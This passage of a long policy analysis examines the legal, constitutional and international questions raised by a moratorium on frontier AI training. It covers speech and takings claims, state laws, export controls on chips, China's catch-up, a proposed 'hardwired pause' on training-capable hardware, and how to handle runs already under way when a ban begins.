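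Courts haven't settled whether a model's output is speech either. Salib (2024), a law professor, argues that it isn't protected. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida was "not prepared to hold" that a chatbot's output was speech, according to *Is AI Chatbot Output Protected Speech Under the First Amendment?* The free-speech group FIRE warns that laws threaten lawful expression when they push developers to restrict what models can do. Mark and Scher sensibly advise legislators to assume that courts will give AI strong protection.

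If courts do, the main danger is that they treat the moratorium as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it happens. Judges presume that prior restraints are unconstitutional. The government failed to justify one in 1971, when it tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War. Mark and Scher think an outright moratorium comes closer to a prior restraint than licensing does. Scher favors a long halt, so he has no motive to exaggerate this risk. (The institute that published their work, in *Constitutional Law and AI Governance*, calls it a starting point rather than the final word.)

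A drafter can reduce the risk with a clause like this:

> This Act limits computing operations. It does not restrict the content of any model's output, or the writing, publication or teaching of any code or research.

The findings at the start of the law should describe the risks of hacking, weapons and loss of control, and leave out complaints about chatbots' opinions. A developer would quote those complaints as evidence that Congress was really regulating speech. Any exception that needs official permission, such as one for training deceptive models to study them, should have clear criteria, a deadline for the decision and a right of appeal. The government should have to justify a refusal.

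Restrictions on research are much harder to defend. The mechanisms Scher catalogs include review of some papers before publication, which would be a prior restraint. In 1979, a federal judge stopped a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, but the government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar information. A moratorium is safer if it controls the use of new methods in large training runs and does not restrict publication. If Congress insists on research limits, it should put them in a separate part of the law and state that the rest remains in force if a court strikes them down.

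Developers may also object to the filings. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* that forcing AI companies to disclose information may violate the First Amendment. Requiring a developer to report a planned number of operations confidentially is about as safe as a disclosure requirement can be. Requiring it to publish an essay on the model's risks would be easier to attack.

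### Whether the government would owe compensation

The Fifth Amendment bars the government from taking private property without paying for it. A law that only restricts how owners use their property can count as a taking if the restriction is severe enough. Developers would argue that a ban on large training runs destroys the value of their chips and half-trained models.

The leading case on temporary bans is *Tahoe-Sierra* (2002). A planning agency at Lake Tahoe had stopped most building on sensitive land for 32 months while it wrote a plan. Landowners argued that the agency automatically owed them compensation because they had lost all use of their land for that time. The Supreme Court disagreed 6 to 3, because the land would recover its value when the ban ended.

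Courts apply a balancing test to temporary bans, weighing the owner's financial loss, what the owner could reasonably have expected when investing, and the character of the government's action. The test comes from *Penn Central* (1978), in which New York City had stopped a railroad company from building an office tower on top of Grand Central Terminal.

Suppose a company owns 100,000 H100s, which cost about $3.1 billion, and expects them to last five years. A two-year moratorium makes it use them to serve customers instead of training models, which cuts its income from the chips by a quarter for those two years, or by a tenth over their whole life. In 1915 the Supreme Court upheld a Los Angeles ban on brickmaking that had cut the value of one man's land from about $800,000 to $60,000, so a company that loses a tenth is very unlikely to win.

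The company has a better claim over a model that was finished but unreleased when the ban began. The Sanders-Casar pause would stop the company from deploying or improving that model. After 32 months, the model may be nearly worthless because newer methods have overtaken it, whereas the land at Lake Tahoe was still there after a moratorium of that length. The government would cite *Andrus v. Allard* (1979), in which the Court let Congress ban the sale of eagle feathers that dealers already owned. The government would probably win, though its case would be weaker than on the chips.

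The Court also suggested in *Tahoe-Sierra* that a moratorium of more than a year might deserve special skepticism, which is a reason not to copy an open-ended pause. The statute should set an end date and explain what the government will do before then. It should also let owners keep their weights and use their chips for anything below the limit. A developer that won a takings claim would normally get money rather than an injunction, so such a claim is more likely to make the moratorium expensive than to stop it.

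Developers could bring related claims against inspections. In 1984 the Court held that trade secrets can be property, and that the government could owe compensation for revealing secrets it had promised to protect. In 1978 it required workplace safety inspectors to get a warrant when an owner refused them entry, but allowed warrants based on a neutral inspection schedule. A moratorium should provide for schedule-based warrants, so that inspectors don't need evidence of a crime to read a job log.

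### Whether "superintelligence" can support a prison term

A criminal law has to give people fair notice of what it forbids and give prosecutors a standard to apply. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a law that lengthened sentences for people previously convicted of crimes carrying a "serious potential risk" of injury. The Court found that part too vague because judges had to imagine the typical version of each crime and then guess how risky it was.

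The Sanders-Casar ban on systems that outperform humans in most domains would require similar guesswork. Suppose a model beats the average adult on 80 of 100 tests and the best experts on 30. It is superintelligent by the first comparison but not by the second, and a different set of tests might give another answer. An executive can't know in advance which tests a jury will hear about.

Prosecutors would point out that juries routinely apply inexact standards, such as whether a driver was reckless. Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote for the Court in 1913 that a person's fate often depends on correctly estimating a matter of degree. An AI model is also a real system that experts can test, unlike the imaginary crimes in *Johnson*. Since the penalties require recklessness, an honest mistake wouldn't lead to prison.

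People can't consciously ignore the risk of crossing a line if nobody can tell them roughly where it is. The phrase "exceeds human cognitive performance" probably can't support a prison term for a borderline system. It might support one if the system were so far ahead of people that no expert disputed it, but prosecutors would then be starting late.

Vagueness claims are already part of AI litigation. xAI complained that Colorado had left terms such as "high-risk artificial intelligence system" for its attorney general to define, according to Baker Botts' *xAI Sues To Enjoin Colorado's AI Act Before June 30 Effective Date* (2026). Colorado's law carried civil penalties of up to $20,000 per violation, and courts are stricter about vagueness when the penalty is prison.

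Congress could keep the broad definition by adding a step before the crime:

> The Secretary may, after a hearing, order a person to stop training or operating a named system that the Secretary finds to be artificial superintelligence. A person who knowingly continues more than 24 hours after receiving the order commits an offense.

The developer could still dispute the finding in court, but it would know exactly what it had to stop doing. The drawback is that nobody could go to prison for building the system before the order was issued, so the limit on operations would have to restrain developers until then.

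### How far an agency may move the threshold

Congress can't give away its power to make laws, but it can let an agency fill in details if the statute contains an "intelligible principle" to guide it. Courts nearly always find one. In *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), the Supreme Court voted 6 to 3 to uphold a system that lets a federal agency set charges on telephone companies to subsidize service. The power at issue in *Touby v. United States* (1991) is closer to a moratorium. Congress had let the attorney general temporarily ban new drugs, and people who made or sold them could go to prison. The Court unanimously upheld the law because it specified what the attorney general had to consider and find before banning a drug.

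Agencies lose in court more often when they stretch an old law. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court required clear authorization from Congress before an agency decides a question of major economic or political importance. Mark and Scher are certain that licensing AI is such a question. They also consider it risky to rely on the Defense Production Act, which Biden used for his AI order, because Congress wrote that law to secure supplies rather than restrict them. A president who wanted a general training moratorium would therefore almost certainly need a new statute.

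Such a statute could authorize changes to the threshold in these words:

> The Secretary may lower the threshold on a written finding that a model trained below it has exceeded a permitted score in Schedule 1. The threshold may not fall below 10^24 operations. If a court sets aside an order under this section, the previous threshold applies.

The required finding supplies the principle, and the floor limits the Secretary's discretion. The last sentence keeps the ban in force if the Secretary loses in court. The yearly adjustment in the Sanders-Casar bill appears to have no such limits, so it is more open to challenge. The Hawley-Blumenthal bill requires congressional approval, which is safe if both chambers pass a resolution and the president signs it. But the Court ruled in 1983 that one chamber can't control an agency's decisions by voting alone.

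The bigger problem is that rulemaking is slow. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule 90 more. That is seven or eight months, not counting drafting. If the operations needed for a given ability fall by a factor of 2.1 to 2.8 a year, they would drop by a third to a half in that time. Congress can exempt threshold orders from White House review and allow public comment after they are issued. The agency would still have to explain its choice of threshold, because courts set aside decisions that ignore the evidence.

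An order that lowers a criminal limit can't punish runs completed before it. But if it took effect 30 days after publication, laboratories could rush through training in that time. The order should bind each registered developer as soon as that developer receives it.

### The federal campaign against state AI laws

Trump can veto a federal moratorium, but a state might try to pass its own. In December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, which set up a process for discouraging and challenging state AI laws, as Proskauer's *Federal Government Intervenes in Case Seeking to Invalidate Colorado AI Law* explains. The order created a group of Justice Department lawyers to bring these challenges. It also told the Commerce Department to withhold some of a $42.5 billion broadband fund from states whose AI laws the department considered onerous, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle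 Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

An executive order can't cancel a state law by itself. Congress can, but in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill. The Obernolte-Trahan draft of June 2026 proposed a narrower, three-year preemption. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* explains that the draft would have left states free to regulate how people use AI models. But it would have preempted a state training ban, which is plainly a law about development. The revised FRONTIER Act would probably leave a state training ban in place.

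With no federal statute blocking them, states have a useful precedent for a moratorium. In 1976 California stopped approving new nuclear power plants until the federal government had found a way to dispose of their waste. Federal law already controlled nuclear safety, but the Supreme Court upheld the moratorium in 1983 because California's reasons were economic. No comparable federal law controls the safety of AI training, so a state could openly give safety as its reason.

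### What happened to Colorado's AI act

Colorado's 2024 act would have required developers of high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions such as hiring. xAI sued on April 9, 2026, before the act took effect. It alleged that the act was vague and violated equal protection, and that the state was forcing it to change what its chatbot Grok expressed.

xAI also argued that Colorado was regulating business in other states, which the Constitution's commerce clause limits. The company has no offices there. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado’s ‘Algorithmic Discrimination’ Law* reports its complaint that the act applied to any system affecting even one Colorado resident, wherever the developer built it. The Justice Department joined the case with its own equal protection claim, objecting that the act exempted some discrimination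 meant to promote diversity.

No court ruled on any of this. On April 27 a magistrate judge approved an agreement between xAI and Colorado. xAI would delay its request for an injunction until the state had finished its rules or replaced the law, and Colorado would not enforce the act until 14 days after a ruling on that request. Mondaq's *Colorado AI Law In Flux* reports that a much narrower replacement became law on May 14 and takes effect on January 1, 2027. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, from the privacy group EPIC, suggests that the change may make some or all of the claims moot.

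The case therefore sets no precedent on state power, but xAI got much of what it wanted in five weeks without a court accepting any of its arguments. If a state agreed to a similar truce over a one-year moratorium, the moratorium could expire without ever being enforced. Most of xAI's claims would be weaker against a training ban, which doesn't dictate what a company's model should express. The commerce claim would depend on where the forbidden training took place.

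### Whether a state could forbid a training run

The main recent case on commerce between states is *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, although nearly all the pork eaten there comes from other states. The Supreme Court upheld the ban and rejected the idea that a state law is automatically invalid because it changes how people do business elsewhere. States still can't favor their own companies, and a law that directly controls conduct in another state is at serious risk of being struck down. Under an older balancing test, judges can also strike down a law whose burden on interstate trade clearly exceeds its local benefits.

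| What the state forbids | Chance in court | How a developer could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Training above the limit in data centers in the state | Good | Use chips in another state |
| Directing such a run from an office in the state | Fairly good | Move the staff |
| Selling access in the state to models trained above the limit | Uncertain | Give up the state's customers |
| Training above the limit anywhere, by any company with customers in the state | Poor | Sue |

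A state could probably forbid a training run inside its borders, but that would achieve little by itself, because an engineer in San Francisco can start a job on chips in Texas. A California ban on directing large runs would be more of an obstacle, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters there and people are harder to move than computing jobs. But a company that expected to earn billions from its next model could open an office in Nevada and direct the run from there.

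The sales ban would hurt developers more, since California has about 39 million people and many software companies. It would follow the pork law fairly closely, but the pork law didn't raise a speech question. Barthold argues that Americans have a right to receive information whatever its source, and a developer would say that California was deciding which models its residents could consult. That claim is stronger against a ban on access than against a limit on chips.

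Florida is trying to restrict AI development without a new statute. WLRN's *Florida AG files to block ChatGPT development and place restrictions on OpenAI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the state's attorney general asked a state court to stop OpenAI from developing any model without independent safeguards and approval. Three days earlier, OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models for the second time in less than three months. An order would probably not reach beyond Florida, according to Tom's Hardware's *Florida attorney general asks judge to bar OpenAI*, because the consumer protection law behind the request provides for injunctions "effective throughout the state". In November a coalition of advocacy groups sued five AI companies to halt further development, according to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026). Without a limit set by a legislature,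 a judge who granted either request would have to decide how much training to allow.

A state ban on local training might be most useful as a test case. A ruling on whether a limit on operations restricts speech would help Congress draft a federal moratorium, and there would be much less at stake than if the question were first decided after the federal law had passed.

### What EU law already allows

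Regulators in the European Union have more power over a model's release than over its training. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to reduce a serious risk and can restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But the act largely exempts research and development before a model reaches the market, so the Commission has no general power to stop a large training run. Privacy regulators can forbid training on unlawfully used personal data, but a developer can avoid such a ban by changing the data. An EU moratorium would need new legislation, and EU courts would mostly ask whether it was proportionate to the danger. A developer would mainly argue that the moratorium violated its freedom to conduct a business, which EU law protects much less strictly than American law protects speech.

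## Training abroad and control of the chip supply

The most common objection to an American moratorium is that companies would train their models abroad, or that rivals would catch up while American companies waited. Congress has considerable power over American companies that train abroad, less over foreign companies in friendly countries, and very little over rival states, so the objection is most serious when the rival is China.

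### American companies that train abroad

Suppose a California company rents 1,600 H100s in Norway, enough to perform 10^25 operations in six months. Congress can make that a crime, just as it did with American companies that bribe foreign officials, but it has to say so. In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly provides otherwise. A clause could read:

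> This Act applies to every United States person, and to every entity that a United States person controls, wherever the training takes place. No person subject to this Act may supply chips, remote access to chips, or model weights to anyone who the person knows or should know intends to exceed the limit.

The word "controls" matters because a subsidiary set up under Norwegian law is legally a foreign company.

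The penalties would still hurt the company, since its executives and most of its customers are in the United States. Inspection is harder because American inspectors can't enter a Norwegian data center without Norway's permission. The statute should therefore make developers keep copies of their foreign job logs in the United States.

Researchers can move abroad more easily than chips can. *We're not ready*, an older Effective Altruism Forum essay, warns that if only some countries paused, many researchers might go elsewhere to continue. American law can restrict what citizens and permanent residents do abroad. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred them from helping advanced chip plants in China without a license, and within days the Dutch company ASML told its American staff to stop serving customers there. But the law can't restrict a French engineer who leaves San Francisco for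 Paris, and many of the people who train frontier models aren't American. A few dozen of them could raise money in Paris and rent the computing for a training run of 10^25 operations, which costs $14 million. They would have to leave their old employer's weights and code behind, so they would start well behind the leaders.

A company could also try to relocate by transferring its models to a new parent company abroad. That transfer is an export, and Commerce's action against two Anthropic models in June showed that it will control exports of models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) describes American export controls as a de facto licensing regime for models. A moratorium could require a license to send the weights of any model trained with more than 10^24 operations abroad, unless the weights are already public.

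### Foreign companies in friendly countries

David Bellamy works at the Institute of Foundation Models, a laboratory backed by the United Arab Emirates. He estimates that the institute's model is about six months behind the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to WKAR's *How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (2026). American officials can influence which chips his colleagues get, even though an American court can't punish them for work that is legal in Abu Dhabi.

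In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's newest chips to the Emirati company G42, on condition that it met security and reporting requirements. That many chips could perform 10^25 operations in about four days. Such licenses could also require buyers to promise not to train above the limit. The United States also claims control over many products that foreign factories make with American technology, including nearly every advanced AI chip made outside China.

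Export controls are weaker on cloud access because export law developed around shipments, and a customer in Abu Dhabi who rents chips in Ohio hasn't imported anything. The House voted in January 2026 to let the Commerce Department control remote access as well, but a moratorium shouldn't depend on a separate bill. The clause above covers remote access directly, including access to the data centers that American cloud companies run abroad. Those companies already know how to cut off a customer. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, found that four vendors had at least partial procedures for limiting, suspending or ending access.

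The political problem may be harder than the legal one. Nick Frosst, a co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, told NPR that a privately coordinated slowdown would "lock in the advantage" of the few laboratories with the most computing power. A legal moratorium on training above 10^25 operations would have a similar effect. American companies would keep selling existing models trained with ten times as many operations, while a Canadian company that had never trained such a model would be barred from doing so. If the law did not cover Canadian companies, they would catch up, and American companies would lobby to end the moratorium. One possible compromise is to make American developers license their existing models to foreign companies on regulated terms, but the developers would strongly object.

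The United States also needs these governments' help. It can't keep the most advanced chipmaking machines out of China without the cooperation of the Netherlands, where ASML makes them. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that the countries with chip export controls could use those controls as leverage against unsafe AI development. That is plausible if they act together, but much less so if one is threatening the others.

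### How soon China could catch up

Congress can't forbid a Chinese company to train AI models in China, so the argument depends on how far behind the Chinese companies are and what would slow them down.

Accounts of the gap between American and Chinese models vary. The Stanford AI Index for 2026 put the difference in overall performance between the two countries' best models at 2.7%, according to *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a report of Chinese commentary by the Russian state outlet Sputnik. Chan (2026), in *China is scared of AI*, calls the models of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Moonshot nearly as powerful as Anthropic's and OpenAI's, but *America First* assumes that only one country can produce a frontier model. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because scores bunch together near the top of a test, so a small difference can represent months of work.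 American laboratories also have models that they haven't released.

The gap in hardware is wider. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* reports that Nvidia's H200, a successor to the H100, has about 32% more processing power and 50% more memory bandwidth than Huawei's 910C, China's best chip at the time. William Fithian, a statistician at the University of California, Berkeley, told Nautilus that all of China has less AI hardware than OpenAI. But a moratorium's limit of 10^26 operations is low compared with what China already has. 100,000 of Huawei's chips could reach it in about 38 days if they ran as efficiently as Nvidia's do. Export controls can therefore restrict how far China goes beyond the limit but can't keep it below.

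American policy has also moved towards selling more chips to China. In December 2025 Trump announced that he would allow H200 exports to China, and the Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that he seemed to have won nothing in return. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) cites an estimate that the policy would let Chinese buyers purchase almost a million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make that year. A million H200s could perform 10^26 operations in three days. If Congress stopped American training while Commerce approved those sales, the sales would undermine the moratorium, so the moratorium should suspend them.

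Smugglers get around the controls too. The Center for a New American Security, a think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000, though the wide range shows that the estimate is very uncertain. In December 2025 the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network that shipped, or tried to ship, at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s. At about $31,000 each, $160 million would buy about 5,000 chips, which could perform 10^25 operations in eight weeks if they all reached one place.

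Chinese companies have often obtained chips and components without smugglers. *The H20 Problem*, from the Institute for Progress, describes how Huawei stockpiled restricted components before the rules took effect. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC also produced more than three million advanced chip dies for Chinese firms, sometimes in violation of American rules, according to the paper. The stockpiling matters to drafters because controls announced months ahead mostly prompt companies to buy before the controls begin.

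Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models what happens if the leading country stops. In the model, the following country advances in two ways:

follower's monthly progress = its own research + about 0.11 × (leader's capability − follower's capability)

The second term represents copying: published methods, distillation and anything else that spreads from the leader. It shrinks as the follower gets closer, so copying alone would never fully close the gap. In Gan's model, the follower starts six months behind, and 81% of its early progress comes from the leader. If the leader halts, the follower catches up in 12 months, or in 4.4 months if it has as much computing power as the leader.

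Gan took both the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and chose the rate of copying to fit them, so the 12 months is an assumption rather than a finding. The more informative result is that, on these assumptions, giving the follower equal computing power cuts the time the leader could safely wait by nearly two-thirds. This is a strong argument for pairing any moratorium with tighter chip controls.

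### The hardwired pause

In early October 2026, more than two dozen researchers in the United States, Britain and Canada published a working paper proposing a different use of the chip supply, a "hardwired pause" of about ten years in which the hardware would limit training. Fithian and another co-author, the Berkeley philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained the proposal to Nautilus.

Governments would stop production of chips that can train frontier models, including the Nvidia chips in today's large data centers. Factories would make inference-only chips instead. While these were scarce, inspectors would register the existing training-capable chips and check that nobody was training on them. As the new chips arrived, governments would phase out the old ones, so that a country that broke the agreement in year six would have few chips left that could train frontier models. Fithian, Holliday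 and the economist Barry Eichengreen add in Mint that scientists could keep some training-capable chips in internationally supervised "preserves" for declared research.

#### What makes a chip inference-only

During inference, a model multiplies its input by its weights, layer after layer, without changing them. Training does this too, then works backward through the layers to calculate how each weight should change, and writes the new weights to memory. In a large training run, thousands of chips must also share their results before the next step can begin, as Stratechery's *The Inference Shift* explains. A chip designer can therefore make training impractical by slowing the links between chips, removing support for arithmetic that inference rarely needs, or making the weights impossible to rewrite.

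Reducing a chip's arithmetic capacity would affect users less than they might expect. When a model writes its answer one token at a time, the chip's arithmetic units are mostly idle while data arrives from memory. Yuan and Long (2026), in *The Economics of AI Decoding Chips*, estimate that utilization of these units is in the single-digit percentages. A chip with a twentieth of the H100's arithmetic capacity could still write answers at a reasonable speed, but reaching 10^25 operations in six months would take 32,000 of them, compared with 1,600 H100s. These chips would be slow at reading long documents, which requires a lot of arithmetic.

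The most secure option is to make the weights permanent, as one existing chip already does. *Hardwired* describes this chip, the HC1 from the Toronto start-up Taalas, which has the weights of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model etched into it. According to Nexithon Technologies' *AMD Bought a Chip That Can't Learn Anything New. That's the Bet* (2026), the HC1 generates almost 17,000 tokens a second, about 48 times as many as Nvidia's chips, and the chipmaker AMD agreed in August to buy Taalas. Chinese researchers, including some at the chip company Cambricon, proposed a similar design in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates* (2025), so both countries could probably make such chips.

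The commercial drawback is that each new model needs a new chip. Eichengreen, Fithian and Holliday point out that this would matter less during a pause, because there would be no new frontier models.

#### Why a few governments could control supply

ASML is the only company that makes extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on chips. *AI breakout time* notes that regulators can trace $400 million purchases like these far more easily than $40,000 ones. The machines depend on mirrors from one German company, Zeiss, and shipping each one takes 20 trucks and three cargo planes. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) says that only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory in AI chips, and that nobody could build a secret factory for frontier chips today. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) counts fewer than 20 fabrication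 plants that inspectors would have to watch.

China also has leverage, because it refines most of the world's rare earths. Each side could therefore disrupt the other's production, which may make an agreement more stable than one that depends on American goodwill.

*The Closing Window* (2026) concludes that chips already sold are much harder to control. Fithian answers that they leave a long paper trail, since a business that buys $10 million of equipment will report it to the tax authorities to get the deduction. This works well for American companies but less well for smuggled chips, whose owners have good reason not to report them.

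#### What the ten years depend on

The estimate depends on the size of a frontier training run. Fithian thinks training OpenAI's Astra took four to six months on more than 100,000 chips, and hiding that many is hard. But better training methods reduce the number of chips needed. The table starts from 100,000 chips running for six months and applies the two rates of algorithmic progress that researchers have measured for the years up to 2023.

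| Years into the pause | Chips needed to repeat the run, at 2.1-fold a year | At 2.8-fold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| 3 | 10,800 | 4,600 |
| 5 | 2,400 | 580 |
| 10 | 60 | 3 or 4 |

If progress continued at either rate, a cheat could reproduce Astra in year ten with chips that fit in one room. The run would still need 10,000 chips by then only if methods improved by no more than about 26% a year. Progress could be that slow, since many methods depend on large runs. Repeating Astra also wouldn't advance the frontier. Still, it would be a mistake to plan on ten years before seeing what happened in the first three, and the researchers say that the length depends on training efficiency.

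They also assume that both the United States and China want to pause and only need proof that the other is doing so. Gan's model suggests why halting chip production might help them keep such a deal. In his example, computing power doubles every six months even while both countries pause, so a secret breakout takes less and less time, and the agreement stops being worth keeping after about 19 months. Halving the cost of monitoring extends that to almost 32 months. If the stock of training-capable chips shrank instead of growing, the countries should have enough time to respond for longer, though better methods would still shorten that time.

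#### Objections to the chip

Experience with export controls suggests that merely slowing the links between chips may not prevent frontier training. Nvidia made the H800 for China with slower links to comply with American rules, but DeepSeek wrote software to work around the limit and trained its V3 model on about 2,000 H800s.

Even a chip with permanent weights can help train other models by generating synthetic data or attempts for reinforcement learning. A small number of old chips could then do the rest of the training. The HC1 also accepts adapters, so an etched model can still learn new skills. Regulators would have to limit the size of adapters or require approval for them.

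Someone would also have to decide which models to etch. If a popular model turned out to have a dangerous flaw that an adapter couldn't fix, the chips would have to be replaced. A government that approves every model could favor the ones whose opinions it likes, which in the United States would raise free-speech problems that a plain limit on operations avoids. The change would also take years, and during that time enforcement would depend on verifying what the old chips do. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* describes what such checks would have to achieve, and its author knew of no prototype that had achieved it.

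### How three plans treat a state that refuses

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would go further than the hardwired pause. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce the agreement's training limit of 10^24 operations and track new chips from the factory. A "pause button" plan from June 2025 includes the registry that tracks chips from factory to owner. It would also build the limit into the chips, using tamper-proof caps on operations, locks on which models can run, and licenses that work offline.

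| Plan | Main control | What a refusing state would face |
|---|---|---|
| Hardwired pause | No new training-capable chips | A cut-off from foreign chips and equipment |
| Draft agreement of Scher and colleagues | Limits on training, chip clusters and research | Sanctions and, at the extreme, destruction of infrastructure |
| Pause button | Caps and licenses built into chips | No license for the chips it buys from members |

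Fithian thinks that suppliers could slow a determined superpower a lot, but that imposing a hardwired pause on it would be much harder than agreeing on one. The pause button is similarly limited because a state that makes its own chips can leave out the locks, and chips sold before the plan began don't have them.

In a talk, *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher discusses using sanctions and the destruction of infrastructure against violators. The threat of destruction could be credible against a small country with one large data center, but carrying it out against China would mean attacking a nuclear power, and few presidents would do that over a training run whose danger experts dispute. For China, all three plans therefore rely on persuasion backed by control of supplies.

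### What governments have said

The White House doubts that a deal with China is possible. Associated Press' *A Global AI Safety Strategy Depends on Cooperation* (2026) reports that, before Xi Jinping's planned visit to Washington in September, David Sacks said China had "already rejected" slowing down and that "we don't have trust and we can't verify". Sacks is too pessimistic about a complete shutdown, which satellites and inspectors could largely confirm. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) points to the 1987 treaty under which American and Soviet inspectors visited each other's missile sites. Sacks is more nearly right about an agreement that lets data centers keep running and forbids only training.

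China accuses the United States of trying to build an AI monopoly, but Cui Tiankai, a former Chinese ambassador to Washington, told a conference in Beijing that the two countries should build up their dialogue on AI. According to Chan, this needn't lead to a pause, because Chinese officials worry more about political unrest, deepfakes and chatbots that discuss Tiananmen than about losing control of superintelligence. They also think AI that can rapidly improve itself is a long way off, and Chinese companies are trying to catch up with American ones. Chan sees some common ground on cyberattacks and runaway systems, though.

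A modest agreement would therefore be easier to reach than a moratorium. Associated Press' *The problem with slowing down AI* reports that Amodei has described a series of increasingly difficult agreements. The easiest would ban narrow and obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. IFP recommends that Washington use its existing AI dialogue with China to prepare verification methods, which would be useful for any of these agreements.

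The UN General Assembly created a 40-member scientific panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in August 2025, with meetings planned for Geneva in 2026 and New York in 2027. The panel assesses evidence, and the dialogue lets governments compare policies. Neither can limit training, and neither covers military AI. The United States told the Security Council in September 2025 that it rejected centralized international control of AI. A binding agreement would more likely start between the United States and China and move to the UN later.

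### Whether the United States should move first

*Who Can Say No?* argues that a company that pauses alone could lose its place at the frontier without making the world safer, and that the same is true of countries. josefely (2026), in *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*, also concludes that a unilateral slowdown doesn't work. In Gan's model, some domestic rules that make the leader's own development safer increase the danger to the world as a whole, because they delay the leader late in the process and let a less careful follower catch up when the models are most powerful.

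If the United States paused first, it would also give up something its negotiators could trade. China has little reason to make concessions in return for a pause that has already begun, particularly if its officials don't think a crisis is near.

The case for an American pause is that part of the danger is domestic. The models that broke into Hugging Face were American, and stopping similar training runs would reduce that risk whatever China did. A pause would also slow China somewhat if much of its progress comes from copying American advances. AI Futures Project considers domestic pacing valuable despite the threat from China, and recommends turning it into an international arrangement as early as possible. *An international AI slowdown is ready* suggests that the United States slow down, open its laboratories to audit, and ask China to do the same. Holliday agrees that an American pause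 might make China more interested in an agreement, though there is little evidence that it would.

A short American moratorium looks defensible if the Commerce Department blocks sales of advanced chips to China, cloud companies stop renting those chips to Chinese developers, and the president offers China reciprocal inspections from the start. With a lead of about six months, the United States could probably wait several months without falling behind, but if the lead is only two months, that would be too long. Waiting two years would be risky if China does not also pause, even though American developers could still improve their methods under the ceiling.

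The lead also depends on keeping the best models secret. If someone stole a model's weights and passed them to China, China would have a frontier model without having to train one. A moratorium should therefore set security standards for stored weights from its first day, including for models that companies have finished but are not allowed to release.

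## Setting the start, the length and the end

From its first day, a moratorium needs rules for securing unreleased models, for training runs already under way, and for companies that hurry to finish a model before the ban begins.

### The rush before the ban

Laboratories would have plenty of warning even if the "immediate pause" that Sanders promises, according to Orlando Advocate, took effect on signature. Once Congress passes a bill, the president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto it. A laboratory with 100,000 B200s could perform 10^26 operations in 13 days, and a fight over a veto would give it weeks more. Gun makers had a similar incentive to act before the federal assault weapons ban of 1994, which let people keep and resell weapons made before it took effect, and they raised production.

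The Constitution doesn't let Congress punish people for training that was legal when they did it. But Congress can take away most of the reward:

> While section 3 is in force, no person shall deploy, or use for AI research, a model whose cumulative training operations first reached 10^25 on or after the reference date.

The drafter then has to choose the reference date. If it is the day a sponsor introduces the bill, companies would have to take every unlikely bill seriously, and a developer that began a run in good faith could lose the use of its model a year later. If it is the day the president signs, the clause does nothing about the rush. The day the first chamber passes the bill is a reasonable compromise, because by then every developer knows the bill may become law.

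### Runs under way and models on the shelf

Letting companies finish the runs they have started would favor whoever had the biggest one, and every laboratory would start something large just in case. It is better to stop them all:

> A person who is training a model above the limit when this section takes effect shall save the weights, stop within 24 hours, and report the run's total operations within seven days.

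The U.S. Senate text of Sanders's data center bill is equally strict about construction, since it forbids continuing a project as well as starting one.

Stopping a run loses little work, because developers save the weights at regular intervals and can resume from the last copy. The chips can serve customers in the meantime. Developers lose more from a long wait, because the saved weights lose value as training methods improve. Suppose a company has completed 60% of a run of 10^26 operations, so that 4 × 10^25 remain. If methods improve 2.5-fold during a one-year ban, training an equally good model from scratch would also take 4 × 10^25 operations, and the saved weights would be worth almost nothing.

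A moratorium needs a separate rule for models that a company has finished but not released. The Sanders-Casar pause would keep them from the public. A milder version would allow the release of any model finished before the reference date if it passed the government's capability tests. That would reduce the temptation to release a model untested, but CAISI would need enough staff to test several models at once.

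Whichever rule the drafter chooses, "deploy" needs a definition. If it means only offering a model to customers, a company's own engineers could spend the whole moratorium using its best unreleased model to invent better training methods. The definition should include internal use, with exceptions for testing the model and defending the company's own systems. Companies would object to losing their best coding assistant, and some safety research would slow down.

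### Four ways to end it

The main difference between the possible endings is what happens if Congress and the president can't agree on anything.

| Ending | Result of a deadlock | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
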